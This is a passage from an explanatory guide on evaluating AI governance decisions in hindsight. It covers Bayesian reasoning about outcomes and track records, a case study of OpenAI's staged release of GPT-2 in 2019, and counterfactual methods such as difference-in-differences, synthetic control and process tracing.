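2. The probability that it was unsound and turned out badly is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20.
3. Together these make 0.38, of which the sound case accounts for 0.18. The probability that the idea was sound is now 0.18 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.47.

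If the idea had turned out well, the same steps would have given a probability of 0.42 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.68, that it was sound. So a bad outcome moves the reviewer from thinking the idea was probably sound to thinking it was slightly more likely unsound, while a good outcome makes the reviewer a little more confident in it. Neither result justifies calling the idea vindicated or discredited.

Wittlin describes a shorter calculation that uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome if the idea was sound divided by its probability if the idea was unsound. Multiplying the odds before the outcome by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Here the odds start at 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5, and the ratio for a bad outcome is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. The new odds are 0.9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.47 that the idea was sound. A ratio of 1 means the outcome is no evidence either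 way.

The table keeps the starting probability at 0.60 and changes how often sound and unsound ideas turn out badly.

| Bad outcome if sound | Bad outcome if unsound | Likelihood ratio of a bad outcome | Probability sound after a bad outcome | Probability sound after a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
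| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

In the third row, unsound ideas always fail, but a failure still leaves a 0.31 probability that the idea was sound, because sound ideas fail 30% of the time. A failure can bring that probability down to 0.05 only if sound ideas fail in at most about 3.5% of cases. So a bad outcome should be decisive only if it would have been very rare for a sound idea. If supporters of a rule argued that companies had no way around it, and companies evaded it within a week, the failure counts heavily against the supporters' reasoning. If they warned from the start that one company in three would evade it, and one in three did, the evasion barely counts against their reasoning.

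The reviewer also has to say what would have made the idea unsound. In the earlier example, the agency put the chance of an accident without the safety test at 10% and expected the test to prevent four in five accidents. Some critics had said the danger was only 2%, too small to justify the test. An accident happens anyway. If the agency was right, the chance of an accident despite the test was 2%, but if the critics were right, it was only 0.4%. The accident therefore supports the agency's view over the critics', and would raise the probability that the agency was right from, for example, 0.60 to 0.88.

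Other critics had accepted the 10% danger but said that the test catches nothing. If they were right, an accident had a 10% chance of happening, compared with 2% if the agency was right, so the accident lowers the probability that the agency was right from 0.60 to 0.23. A commentator who says that the accident proves the policy was a mistake has to choose between these criticisms. Both figures concern whether the agency's beliefs were true. As with the urns, the accident should have less effect on a judgment of whether the agency had good reason to hold those beliefs.

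Well-founded expectations can also change the outcome. Bronfman's *Rationality in Hindsight*, a philosophical paper about failed predictions in policy debates, gives the example of a sinking ship with a single life raft. If the evidence suggests that the raft will reach the shore, more passengers climb in, which makes it slightly less likely to arrive. Warnings about AI can instead help prevent harm. If good evidence of a coming misuse leads companies and police to prepare, the misuse may never happen. Its absence is then poor evidence that the warning was unfounded, and in an extreme case it could even support the warning.

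With that exception, Bronfman argues that a failed prediction is some evidence that making it was not rational. Supporters of a failed policy often reply that their evidence was misleading and that they were unlucky. They may be right. Suppose someone is 99.99% sure that a coin is fair and gives the other 0.01% to its having heads on both sides. If the coin then lands heads ten times in a row, they should still be about 91% sure that it is fair, but they can't claim that the ten heads made no difference. In the same way, supporters may keep believing that their judgement was sound, as long as they accept that the case for it has become weaker.

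Bronfman also considers whether it is unfair to criticise people in light of something they could not have known. Someone who dislikes cherries might turn down a cherry cake, then tell a friend who ate some that the friend should have resisted. The criticism may be correct, but the critic never faced the same temptation. A reviewer who learned the outcome before reading the file is in a similar position. Bronfman suggests that critics admit they might well have reasoned the same way, and say that the outcome has helped to show a better way to reason.

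### Many cases

One outcome is weak evidence, but a long series could be strong evidence. Bronfman imagines two people who claim to be experts, one of whom is faking. They predict the same events, and over a long run one is mostly right while the other does no better than chance. Observers gradually gain evidence about which is the real expert, starting with the first event on which the two disagree. Hedden also thinks track records can help show which ways of weighing evidence work.

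How long a run is needed depends on how much better than chance the expert is. Suppose someone's favoured AI governance ideas succeed 60% of the time, and observers want to distinguish this person from one whose ideas succeed 50% of the time. They accept a 5% risk of crediting the 50% person with skill, and want an 80% chance of recognising the 60% person. In statistical terms this is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The required number of cases is approximately

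n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 153

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much single results vary, and the divisor is the difference that the observers want to detect. They need fewer cases to detect larger differences, about 37 for a success rate of 70% and 15 for 80%. For a success rate of 55%, they would need more than 600.

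Nobody has backed 153 AI governance ideas that governments or companies then adopted and that had clear results. Someone with 12 successes in 20 would match the 60% rate, but a person guessing by coin toss would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. That record is only 1.5 times as probable for a judge who is right 60% of the time as for one who is right half the time. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now be 60% sure that the record belongs to the better judge.

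Even this assumes that the cases are independent, but the outcomes of AI governance ideas usually have shared causes. Someone who supports export controls, licences for the largest models and strict company safeguards has probably assumed each time that AI will become dangerous soon, and perhaps that developers will keep needing large amounts of compute. All three ideas may look excessive if AI progress slows sharply, or prudent if it speeds up. The commentator would then appear to have been right or wrong three times, though most of the evidence would come from how fast AI progressed.

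A serious accident could change the reputation of dozens of ideas in a week, whether or not they had much to do with it. Similar laws in different countries are not fully separate cases, because the same few companies often sell the same models in all of them. And a government that enforces its rules badly will tend to make every idea it adopts look worse.

Statisticians measure such dependence with the correlation r, which is 0 for unrelated outcomes and 1 for outcomes that always agree. If ideas succeed 60% of the time and r is 0.3, the success of one raises the probability that another succeeds to 72%, and its failure lowers it to 42%. With the same correlation between every pair, n cases carry as much information about the success rate as this many independent ones:

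effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 20 ideas and r = 0.3, this is 20 ÷ 6.7, or about 3. The formula follows from the variance of an average. Adding cases steadily makes the average of independent results more reliable, but when results are correlated, the variation they share doesn't average out.

| Correlation between outcomes | Effective number for 20 ideas | Most that any number of ideas can count for |
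|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |

The last column is 1 divided by r. At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand ideas would still count for fewer than four independent ones, so observers could never reach the 153 they need. No one has measured r for AI governance ideas, and 0.3 is only an illustration, but r would have to be below about 0.0065 for anyone's record to be long enough.

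For now, a person's record in AI governance, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of their judgement. If 20 ideas count as only 3 independent ones, a record of 12 successes favours the better judge by a factor of only about 1.06 instead of 1.5. Being wrong about five ideas for the same reason is close to making one mistake, and being right about five may come from one lucky guess about the pace of progress. People who made the same guess will all look wise if it was right, so their agreement adds little evidence.

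Observers can learn more from a commentator's record by judging predictions that depend less on the pace of AI, such as whether companies would comply with a rule, whether an agency could hire enough inspectors, or how long a licence would take to process. Commentators make many more of these predictions than they have ideas adopted, and the outcomes are clearer. The predictions can be scored only if people state them in advance with dates. They test someone's understanding of institutions more than their understanding of AI, so a person who scores well may still be wrong about AI.

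How observers select the cases matters too. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) uses Bayes' rule to show that accurate forecasts look biased when an evaluator groups them by outcome. In its example of shop sales, every forecast for a product that sold nothing on a given day was too high, because a sensible forecast of average sales is above zero.

The same thing happens with policies. Suppose supporters give 50 ideas an 80% chance of success and another 50 a 40% chance, and these probabilities are right. Forty of the first group and 20 of the second succeed. The 40 failures had an average forecast of 50%, so a critic who looks only at them will call the supporters overconfident. The 60 successes had an average forecast of 67%, so an admirer who looks only at those will call the same people too cautious. Grouping the ideas by forecast instead shows that 80% of the first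 group and 40% of the second succeeded, as predicted.

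## Reconstruct the decision as it stood: the staged release of GPT-2

A single outcome is weak evidence of the judgement behind it, so a fair verdict has to rest mostly on the decision as it looked at the time. Reviewers who know the result can't forget it, but they can rebuild the original position from documents in five steps:

1. Fix the date. A policy that unfolds over months contains several decisions, and each needs its own date because people knew different things at each one.
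2. List the options open on that date, including delay and doing nothing.
3. Collect the announcements, forecasts, test results and objections that people wrote at the time. Look for dated copies, because organisations edit their web pages.
4. Record the aims that the decision makers stated and the costs they expected, so that nobody marks the policy against an aim it never had.
5. Separate what the decision makers knew from what they could have found out in time and at a reasonable price. Reviewers may blame them for not looking, but not for missing what nobody could have learned.

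### The decision of 14 February 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. AI researchers usually shared their models, but OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model, and the code for generating text with it.

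OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains the staged release. OpenAI feared people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, mass-produce abusive or fake social media posts, and automate spam and phishing. It also wanted to give the AI community time to discuss such systems, and to set an example for later decisions about publishing risky research. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first.

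OpenAI had several other options. It could have published everything, or published the paper without any model. It could have given the full model to selected researchers under contract, which it began to do in May. It could also have let outsiders use the model through a service that it controlled and could switch off, as it did with later models from June 2020.

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the model and promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months. The term "staged release" first appeared in May, when OpenAI updated the web page announcing that decision, and MIT Technology Review reported in August that the company had revised its stance. Someone judging the February decision is therefore judging a choice to withhold the model and review the matter later. OpenAI may already have had a schedule in mind, but it had not announced one.

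The evidence for danger was thin. OpenAI's staff had seen the model write reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it also repeated itself and described fires burning under water. They had adapted it to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating, which suggested that a spammer could do something similar. In its announcement, OpenAI gave no figure for the probability of misuse, the likely damage or the harm from withholding the model. It also did not name any finding that would lead it to publish the rest.

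OpenAI could have learned more about some of this before deciding, for example by testing whether the model helped people impersonate others. Other labs' plans were harder to discover. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) recall in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, a report by OpenAI staff and outside partners, that in February they were unsure whether and how quickly other labs would publish similar systems. Researchers usually keep unpublished work private, and even later OpenAI mostly could not find out how far attempts to replicate GPT-2 had got.

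### Critics, defenders and the lone-critic trap

The day after the announcement, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that academics who worked on language processing were largely negative, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret only to attract media attention. One AI publication printed an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model.

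Howard agreed that the method was mainly a larger version of earlier work, but thought the critics had missed how much the results would matter to society. He estimated that training a copy of the model in a month would take about 80 graphics processors, costing around $50,000 to rent, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could do it for about $20,000 by buying eight processors. Howard used only public information, so OpenAI could have known in February roughly how long its head start would last and who could afford to copy the model.

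From this, Howard argued that withholding the model would give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare. But a foreign government running a disinformation campaign could easily pay $100,000, while many people trying to defend against it could not. Howard was sure that people would use the technology maliciously, but he admitted that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

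Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. Zelikman's main worry was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support, because the model could produce endless short comments that all looked different. Zelikman answered those who called the model unremarkable by citing its score of 8.6 on a test of predicting the next word in long passages, where lower is better. The previous record was 99, and humans score about 1 to 2. Zelikman expected someone to put a copy online within a few months, perhaps to spite OpenAI, but thought a low-stakes case was good practice.

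With so many people offering opinions, some were bound to look wise afterwards. If 20 people object to a policy for unrelated reasons, each with a 10% chance of proving correct, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. People then remember the critic who was right and ask why nobody listened, even though all 20 objections had the same chance of proving correct. To avoid this lone-critic trap, reviewers should ask how good the critic's reasons were at the time, and whether those reasons proved correct as well as the conclusion. It also helps to know how often the critic objects, since someone who opposes every precaution will be right about each one that proves unnecessary.

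The objections to OpenAI's decision become easier to compare as parts of one calculation. Let p be the chance that publishing the full model at once leads to serious misuse, H the damage this would do, s the share of the damage that a delay would avoid, and C the cost of the delay. Delay is the better bet if

p × s × H > C

If the damage would be 50 times the cost of the delay, and the delay would prevent a fifth of the damage, p has to exceed 10%. If others can copy the model so quickly that the delay prevents only a twentieth, p has to exceed 40%.

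Critics who called the model nothing special were suggesting that p was low. Those who stressed how easily others could copy it, and Howard, who worried about defenders going without it, were arguing that s was low. People who valued open research thought C was high. An absence of misuse would support only the claim that p or H was low. It would not show that openness matters more than OpenAI thought, and it would be little evidence of whether the company wanted publicity.

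Critics who thought p was low don't all deserve the same credit. Many objected that the method was not new, but an old method can still be dangerous at a larger scale. A critic who had said that spammers would find the model too unreliable and awkward to use would have had a better reason, which OpenAI's monitoring later supported.

### From February to November

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages, making each decision separately and with more evidence than the one before. The table uses OpenAI's later parameter counts, which are slightly higher for the smaller versions than the counts it first announced.

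| Month in 2019 | Version published | What OpenAI had learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Its own tests of the model |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model of this strength |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and readers found its news articles almost as credible as real ones |
| November | 1.5 billion | Others had released larger models, and readers found the full version only slightly more credible than the August one |

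In May OpenAI also gave the two larger versions to partners who were studying misuse and ways to detect machine-written text. In a study by partners at Cornell University, one group of readers judged 72% of GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% of articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It still planned to publish the full version within a few months unless misuse of the August version or a partner's findings changed its mind.

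By November the reasons for waiting had weakened. In another Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. Larger models from other developers were already available, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the AI community a test case of a complete staged release, which is a different aim from preventing misuse. Someone could reasonably support the delay in February and think it had gone on too long by October.

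### What OpenAI found when it looked for misuse

Solaiman and colleagues divided potential abusers into three groups: people with few skills, people able to program a malicious tool, and well-resourced organisations such as state-backed groups. They monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, and a small number of explicit plans, but no direct misuse. These people showed little technical understanding, and discussion had declined by mid-May. At the full release in November, OpenAI reported some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written code for it.

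This is fairly good evidence about the first two groups, who tend to talk in public, but poor evidence about the third. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that states and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe, and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to countering them. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. These were the organisations Howard feared most, and they could have trained a copy without waiting for OpenAI.

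The monitoring also took place before the public had the full model, so it could show only that people were not misusing the smaller versions. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was technically possible by adapting GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too inaccurate to use on its own.

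### Three later verdicts

Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, revisited it five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that all the feared misuses it listed did happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and so far with less serious effects than expected. The most disruptive use, mass-producing low-quality text to make money online, was not on the list. OpenAI has similarly reported that misuse of GPT-3 and later models often took different forms from those it had feared most.

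Clark's self-criticisms don't all count equally against the original decision. One is that misuse came later than expected, which the team could only learn afterwards. But Clark also says that the team ran too few experiments to support its claims, and that it imagined what an evil OpenAI would do with the model when few abusers had anything like OpenAI's skills. The team could have noticed both of these problems at the time.

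Clark also suspects that withholding the model backfired by making people want to build their own to prove OpenAI wrong. Zelikman had predicted something like this in 2019, so OpenAI could have foreseen it. The evidence is mixed. Solaiman and colleagues report that a group connected with Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. But a student at the Technical University of Munich who had replicated GPT-2 decided not to publish it after discussing it with researchers. Clark counts GROVER, a model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, among the systems that OpenAI's caution encouraged, but GROVER's developers also held back their largest versions at first.

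OpenAI gave a second verdict in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive as a sudden leap, and so practised for it by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It gave the withholding of GPT-2 as an example. OpenAI now expects gradual progress, and thinks that releasing models and learning from their use makes later ones safer. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes a different version that calls the caution "disproportionate", which is closer to an admission of error.

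Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports Brundage's reply that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, just as it now recommends. Brundage feared that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone worried about a model, and that OpenAI would keep releasing models unless someone produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. TechCrunch reported that Brundage also accepted that, in hindsight, publishing the full model at once "prob. would have been OK". In Brundage's view, this does not show that publishing it would have been responsible given the information available at the time.

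The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage on the motive. In the February announcement, OpenAI justified the decision by citing the risk of ordinary misuse such as spam and fake news, and did not mention a sudden leap. Clark remembers seeing GPT-2 as one point on a curve and expecting that simply making it larger would produce stronger successors, which is closer to the gradual view. But OpenAI's account has some basis, because the announcement presented the decision partly as practice for a time when safety concerns would be greater. Brundage also overstates the case in calling the launch "100% consistent" with the later approach, because in February OpenAI had not announced any further steps.

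All three verdicts come from people or companies with an interest in the answer. Brundage and Clark were judging their own work, and OpenAI now sells access to its models and has reasons to prefer an account that favours releasing them. Their disagreement over what the decision makers were thinking can be checked against the record. To support its claim that the caution was too great for the danger, OpenAI would need an estimate of the danger as it looked in 2019, and the 2025 statement does not include one.

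### What the absence of harm can mean

When a feared harm does not appear after a precaution, the precaution may have been needless because the harm was never likely, it may have worked, or it may have been useless against a real danger and people were lucky. The table lists the evidence that would support each explanation and what the GPT-2 record contains.

| Reading | Evidence that would support it | What the record contains |
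|---|---|---|
| Needless | People have full access to the model and still do little harm with it | Full access from November 2019; the feared misuse came mostly with stronger, later systems |
| Effective | Abusers try the smaller versions and fail for lack of the larger one, or defenders use the extra time to stop attacks | New detectors and research, but no report of an attack that they stopped |
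| Lucky | Capable people plan or prepare misuse, then give up for unrelated reasons | A few plans by people without the skills to carry them out; little information about states |

The view that the staged release was needless has the most support, at least for ordinary spammers and trolls. They had the August version, which readers found nearly as credible as the full model, and OpenAI saw no progress towards using it. They seem to have lacked skill and convenient tools more than they lacked a larger model. Clark, too, thinks that large-scale misuse had to wait until the technology became much easier to use. But users and possible victims had had nine months of warnings by the time the full model was public. To tell whether the staged release was needless or effective, a reviewer would want a similar model published without any warning. The Brown group's copy does not qualify, because it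 appeared in August, after six months of public argument. Methods for estimating a policy's effects can narrow the uncertainty, but they can't supply that case.

The absence of harm is also weak evidence about how large the danger had been. Suppose OpenAI's staff had thought that releasing the full model immediately carried a 20% chance of serious, visible misuse, while sceptics put it at 2%. The staff would then have given an 80% chance of no such misuse, and the sceptics 98%. If OpenAI had released the model at once and no such misuse had followed, a reviewer who had thought the two views equally likely should, by Bayes' rule, still give the staff's view a 45% chance of being the better one. With a precaution in place, the shift would be even smaller, because the staff would also have expected less misuse.

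People tend to draw a much stronger conclusion. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied near misses, events that could easily have ended badly but by chance did not. Participants judged a manager whose project had escaped failure by luck much as they judged one whose project had simply succeeded. People who knew of an earlier near miss also made riskier choices than people who did not. They seem to have counted the lucky escape as a success and so felt safer.

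Nobody has shown that GPT-2 was a near miss. Research on near misses is about events with a real chance of disaster, and the public record contains no capable attacker who came close to causing one with GPT-2. If it was a near miss, an AI company that remembers it as a false alarm would make the same mistake with a more dangerous model. The research is still a reason not to treat a run of harmless releases as proof that the next will be harmless. Mowshowitz argues that because AI is improving exponentially, anyone who waits for visible harm before acting will act too late.

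Mowshowitz also argues that the worries about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, and that releasing a model gradually lets a company test whether it is harmless while the company can still turn it off. The second claim fits a hosted service better than GPT-2, because OpenAI could hold back the next version but could not take back the smaller ones once people had downloaded them.

### The cost, the lessons and the verdict

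Staged release delayed the full model by nine months, though a similar model was public after about six. During that time, independent researchers and small companies could not build on it unless they had about $100,000 or an agreement with OpenAI. Partners got access only after extensive negotiations. Nobody has estimated the size of this loss, but Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher whom Zelikman quotes, regretted the applications and start-ups that people could not build, though he thought the company had acted responsibly.

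The caution had another drawback that OpenAI does not seem to have expected. Solaiman and colleagues think the media attention following the first announcement led people on the forums to discuss misusing GPT-2. An ordinary release might have attracted less interest from the people OpenAI was worried about.

During the staged release, OpenAI learned how credible readers found each size of model, how poorly detectors worked when someone adapted the model or changed the way it chose words, and how difficult it was to arrange access for outsiders. It also published a template for sharing agreements and called for better communication between labs. OpenAI could have done most of this research with every size of the model already public. But only a staged release allowed the findings on one version to affect the decision about the next.

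Other developers have used the method since, with uneven results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the model itself later. Someone leaked the model after 12 days. The stages still have no standard length, although serious research on social effects can take months or years.

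The record allows a moderately firm verdict on the February decision. Withholding the full model for a limited time was a defensible bet, because OpenAI could end the delay at any time but could never recall a published model. OpenAI's reasoning was weaker than it should have been, because it had run too few tests, had not estimated the odds, and had not said what would change its mind. The case for waiting until November to release the full model is weaker still, and depends on how useful a complete test case was to other developers.

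It is much less certain whether the delay prevented any harm. It probably prevented little, because the least skilled abusers failed to use the versions they had, and the most capable ones could train their own. To be more confident, a reviewer would need unpublished OpenAI documents, above all any forecasts staff wrote down before the announcement. If staff had written in early February 2019 that the chance of serious misuse was 20%, and given reasons, the caution would look sensible. If they had privately estimated 1% and expected the headlines to be useful, the critics who suspected a publicity stunt would have a much better case, and that case would not depend on the absence of misuse.

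## Estimate what would have happened without the policy

The documents from 2019 help reviewers judge whether OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-2 was sensible at the time, but they are much less useful for judging whether the delay changed anything. For that, reviewers have to estimate what would have happened without the delay, which nobody can observe. People who agree on every observed fact can therefore still disagree about whether a policy worked.

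### The policy effect

The effect of a policy is a subtraction:

policy effect = observed outcome − counterfactual outcome

In a hypothetical case, a country restricts a rival's access to AI technology to stay ahead. When the restriction begins, the rival's best models are 12 months behind. Three years later they are 6 months behind. Critics call the restriction a failure because the lead has halved, but they are assuming the lead would have stayed at 12 months without it.

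| Lag without the restriction | Observed lag | Change since the start | Policy effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 months | −6 months | +4 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | −6 months | 0 |
| 8 months | 6 months | −6 months | −2 months |

If the lag would have fallen to 2 months without the restriction, the restriction added 4 months. If it would have been 8 months, the restriction shortened the lag by 2, perhaps by pushing the rival to develop its own suppliers sooner. A before-and-after comparison gives the same result in all three rows, so it can't show whether the restriction worked.

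Suppose a reviewer thinks the lag without the policy would have been either 2 months, with probability p, or 8 months. The policy's expected effect is then 4p − 2(1 − p), or 6p − 2 months, which is positive when p is above one third. A supporter and a critic may disagree about p without either mentioning it. They may also be comparing the policy with different alternatives. If the lag would have been 2 months with no policy and 5 with a milder restriction, the strict restriction gained 4 months over no policy but only 1 over the milder one.

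The UK government lists four influences besides the policy that can change an outcome: broader trends, coincidence, other policies and selection bias. In the invented case, cheaper training methods might have spread everywhere, and the rival's own government might have started a subsidy. Selection bias arises because governments tend to restrict a rival that is already catching up, and its lag would probably have kept shrinking anyway.

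A before-and-after comparison is sometimes good enough, but few outcomes in AI are sufficiently isolated from other influences. The UK government gives the example of a project that supplies water to a village. If households then spend less time fetching water, evaluators can credit the project, because nothing else would have reduced that time.

Interrupted time series analysis improves on the plain comparison by extending the earlier trend. If the lag had been shrinking by 2 months a year, the trend alone would have brought it to 6 months after three years, which would mean the restriction had no effect. But the method requires a long run of measurements and no other disturbance around the starting date. AI capabilities have been measured for only a short time, and new techniques keep interrupting the trend, so extending it is unreliable.

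### Comparison groups

A randomised trial uses a lottery to decide which people, firms or places receive a policy. The groups then differ only by chance, even in unmeasured ways, so a later gap between their average outcomes is an estimate of the policy's effect. According to the UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026), a trial needs enough participants, a lottery before the policy starts, no effect of the policy on the group without it, and no undue ethical risk in withholding it.

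Rules for the most advanced models do not meet most of these conditions. Only a few companies build such models, and a rule that applied to half of them would soon influence the rest. Regulators could still randomise smaller measures. For example, they could choose at random which of several hundred firms that use AI in recruitment to inspect this year. They could also inspect every firm in random order and use the firms still waiting as the comparison.

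Trials also separate a measure's effect on everyone it targets from its effect on those who act on it, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting both. Suppose a regulator sends safety guidance to a random half of firms, and a quarter of the recipients follow it. If recipients then average one complaint a year fewer than the other firms, sending the guidance prevented one complaint a year per recipient. Following it prevented an average of four a year at each firm that did so, provided that the guidance changed nothing at the recipients that ignored it and that none of the other firms followed it.

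Without a lottery, evaluators may still find a group that the policy did not reach. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in that group from the change in the affected group:

policy effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group)

The result is right only if both groups would have moved in parallel without the policy. An example is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which the EU announced in 2016 and began to apply in 2018. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a digest from an American economic research organisation, reports that between 2014 and the period after the law took effect, US investors' monthly deals rose from about 200 to about 350 in American ventures and fell from about 80 to about 50 in EU ventures.

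A before-and-after comparison suggests that EU ventures lost 30 deals a month. If their deals would otherwise have risen by 150 a month, as American ones did, the loss is 180. If they would have grown at the same rate as American deals, they would have reached 140, and the loss is 90. These are rough calculations from a graph, and the choice between the two assumptions depends on how EU and American deals moved before 2016. American ventures are also an imperfect comparison group, because some investors may have moved money there from Europe. Each deal that moved would be counted twice, as a European loss and as American growth.

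Difference-in-differences suits AI rules that start on a known date and affect some people but not others. *How to Disclose?* (2026) applies it to the AI disclosure policy that the crowdfunding site Kickstarter introduced in August 2023. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) uses a related model to estimate how US state regulation of AI-generated content affected candidates' use of it. This model accounts for stable differences between the units it compares and for changes that affect them all at once.

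The results suggest that regulation slightly reduced candidates' use of AI. The largest reduction among the paper's checks came from a version with a different rule for deciding where regulation applied. It gave an estimate of −0.063, or roughly 6% less AI content, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.073 to −0.052. That narrow interval accounts only for statistical noise. The analysis leaves out roughly 45% of candidates because the researchers could not measure their AI use. About 97% of the rest used some AI content, so the study can detect changes in how much they used but can hardly detect changes in whether they used any. A drop in AI content also doesn't necessarily mean that fewer voters are deceived by it.

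Synthetic control is useful when no single place resembles the one with the policy. Evaluators take a pool of places without the policy and find the weighted average that best reproduces the affected place's past. To estimate what would have happened without the policy, they track this average, or "synthetic clone", after the policy begins. According to GOLTC's *synthetic control methods*, a guide for researchers on long-term care, the method does not require assuming that the places would have followed parallel trends without the policy.

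The UK government's example is California's tobacco control programme. The economists Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used cigarette sales per person from 1970 to 1988 to build a synthetic California from other states. Sales then fell faster in the real California than in the synthetic one. The economists estimated that by 2000 Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs per person a year than they would have without the programme. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole fall to the programme, including the part that also occurred in the synthetic California.

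This method could work for a US state law on AI in hiring if regulators had counted complaints the same way for years and enough other states still had no such law. It works poorly for a national restriction aimed at China, because no combination of other countries closely matches China's AI development, and the restriction could affect those countries too.

### Evidence from a single case

Many AI policies apply to a whole country, or to every leading developer, from the same day, which can leave evaluators without a suitable comparison. For such cases, the UK government suggests theory-based methods, which test the chain of causes within the case. These can show that a policy contributed to a result, but not precisely how much.

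In process tracing, a reviewer writes down how the policy is supposed to have produced the result, adds the rival explanations, and works out what evidence each would have left behind. Suppose an AI company postpones a release two months after a testing rule takes effect. The regulator credits the rule, while others think the company had run short of computing power. The UK government describes three kinds of test, which could work as follows:

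- **Hoop test:** the regulator's claim must pass it to survive. If managers did not know that the rule applied to them, it can hardly have caused the delay. If they did know, little follows, because they would probably have known in any case.
- **Smoking gun test:** an internal message from before the delay gives the rule as the reason. Finding one strongly supports the claim, but its absence proves little, since managers don't always write their reasons down.
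- **Straw in the wind:** a spokesperson later says that the company takes the rule seriously. This barely changes the probability either way.

Bayes' rule turns these descriptions into numbers. The table starts from a 50% probability that the rule caused the delay, and all the probabilities in it are invented.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the rule caused the delay | Chance if it did not | Probability of the claim if found | Probability if not found |
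|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers knew of the rule | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Internal message giving the rule as the reason | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Supportive public statement | 55% | 45% | 55% | 45% |

The answers are only as reliable as the probabilities reviewers enter. Both explanations may also be true, since a company short of computing power may welcome a rule that gives it a respectable reason to wait.

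The GPT-2 case allows a hoop test. If the delay prevented misuse, some people should have tried to misuse the smaller versions and failed. OpenAI's monitors found no working attempts, so the claim that the delay prevented misuse looks weak for the abusers they could observe.

Evaluators at the World Bank recommend process tracing for intangible work such as building institutions. The method could therefore help assess a government institute that tests AI models, for example by determining whether a developer changed a model because of the institute's findings. The main obstacle is getting access to the most informative documents, which usually belong to the companies.

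Contribution analysis covers a whole programme. It starts from a theory of change, which is a step-by-step account of how the policy should lead to the result. Reviewers can reasonably claim that the policy contributed if four things hold:

1. The theory is plausible, and at least some of the key people involved agree with it.
2. Officials carried out the planned activities.
3. The expected results followed, link by link.
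4. Reviewers have examined the other influences, and have either ruled them out or acknowledged their share.

For a law requiring developers to report accidents, the links might be that companies file reports, regulators read them, regulators warn other companies, and those companies fix the fault. Reviewers who found thousands of reports but no warnings would know that the process had failed after companies filed their reports. The UK government advises against the method when delivery varies widely, which is a problem for policies that each company writes for itself.

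### Counterfactuals for one-off policies

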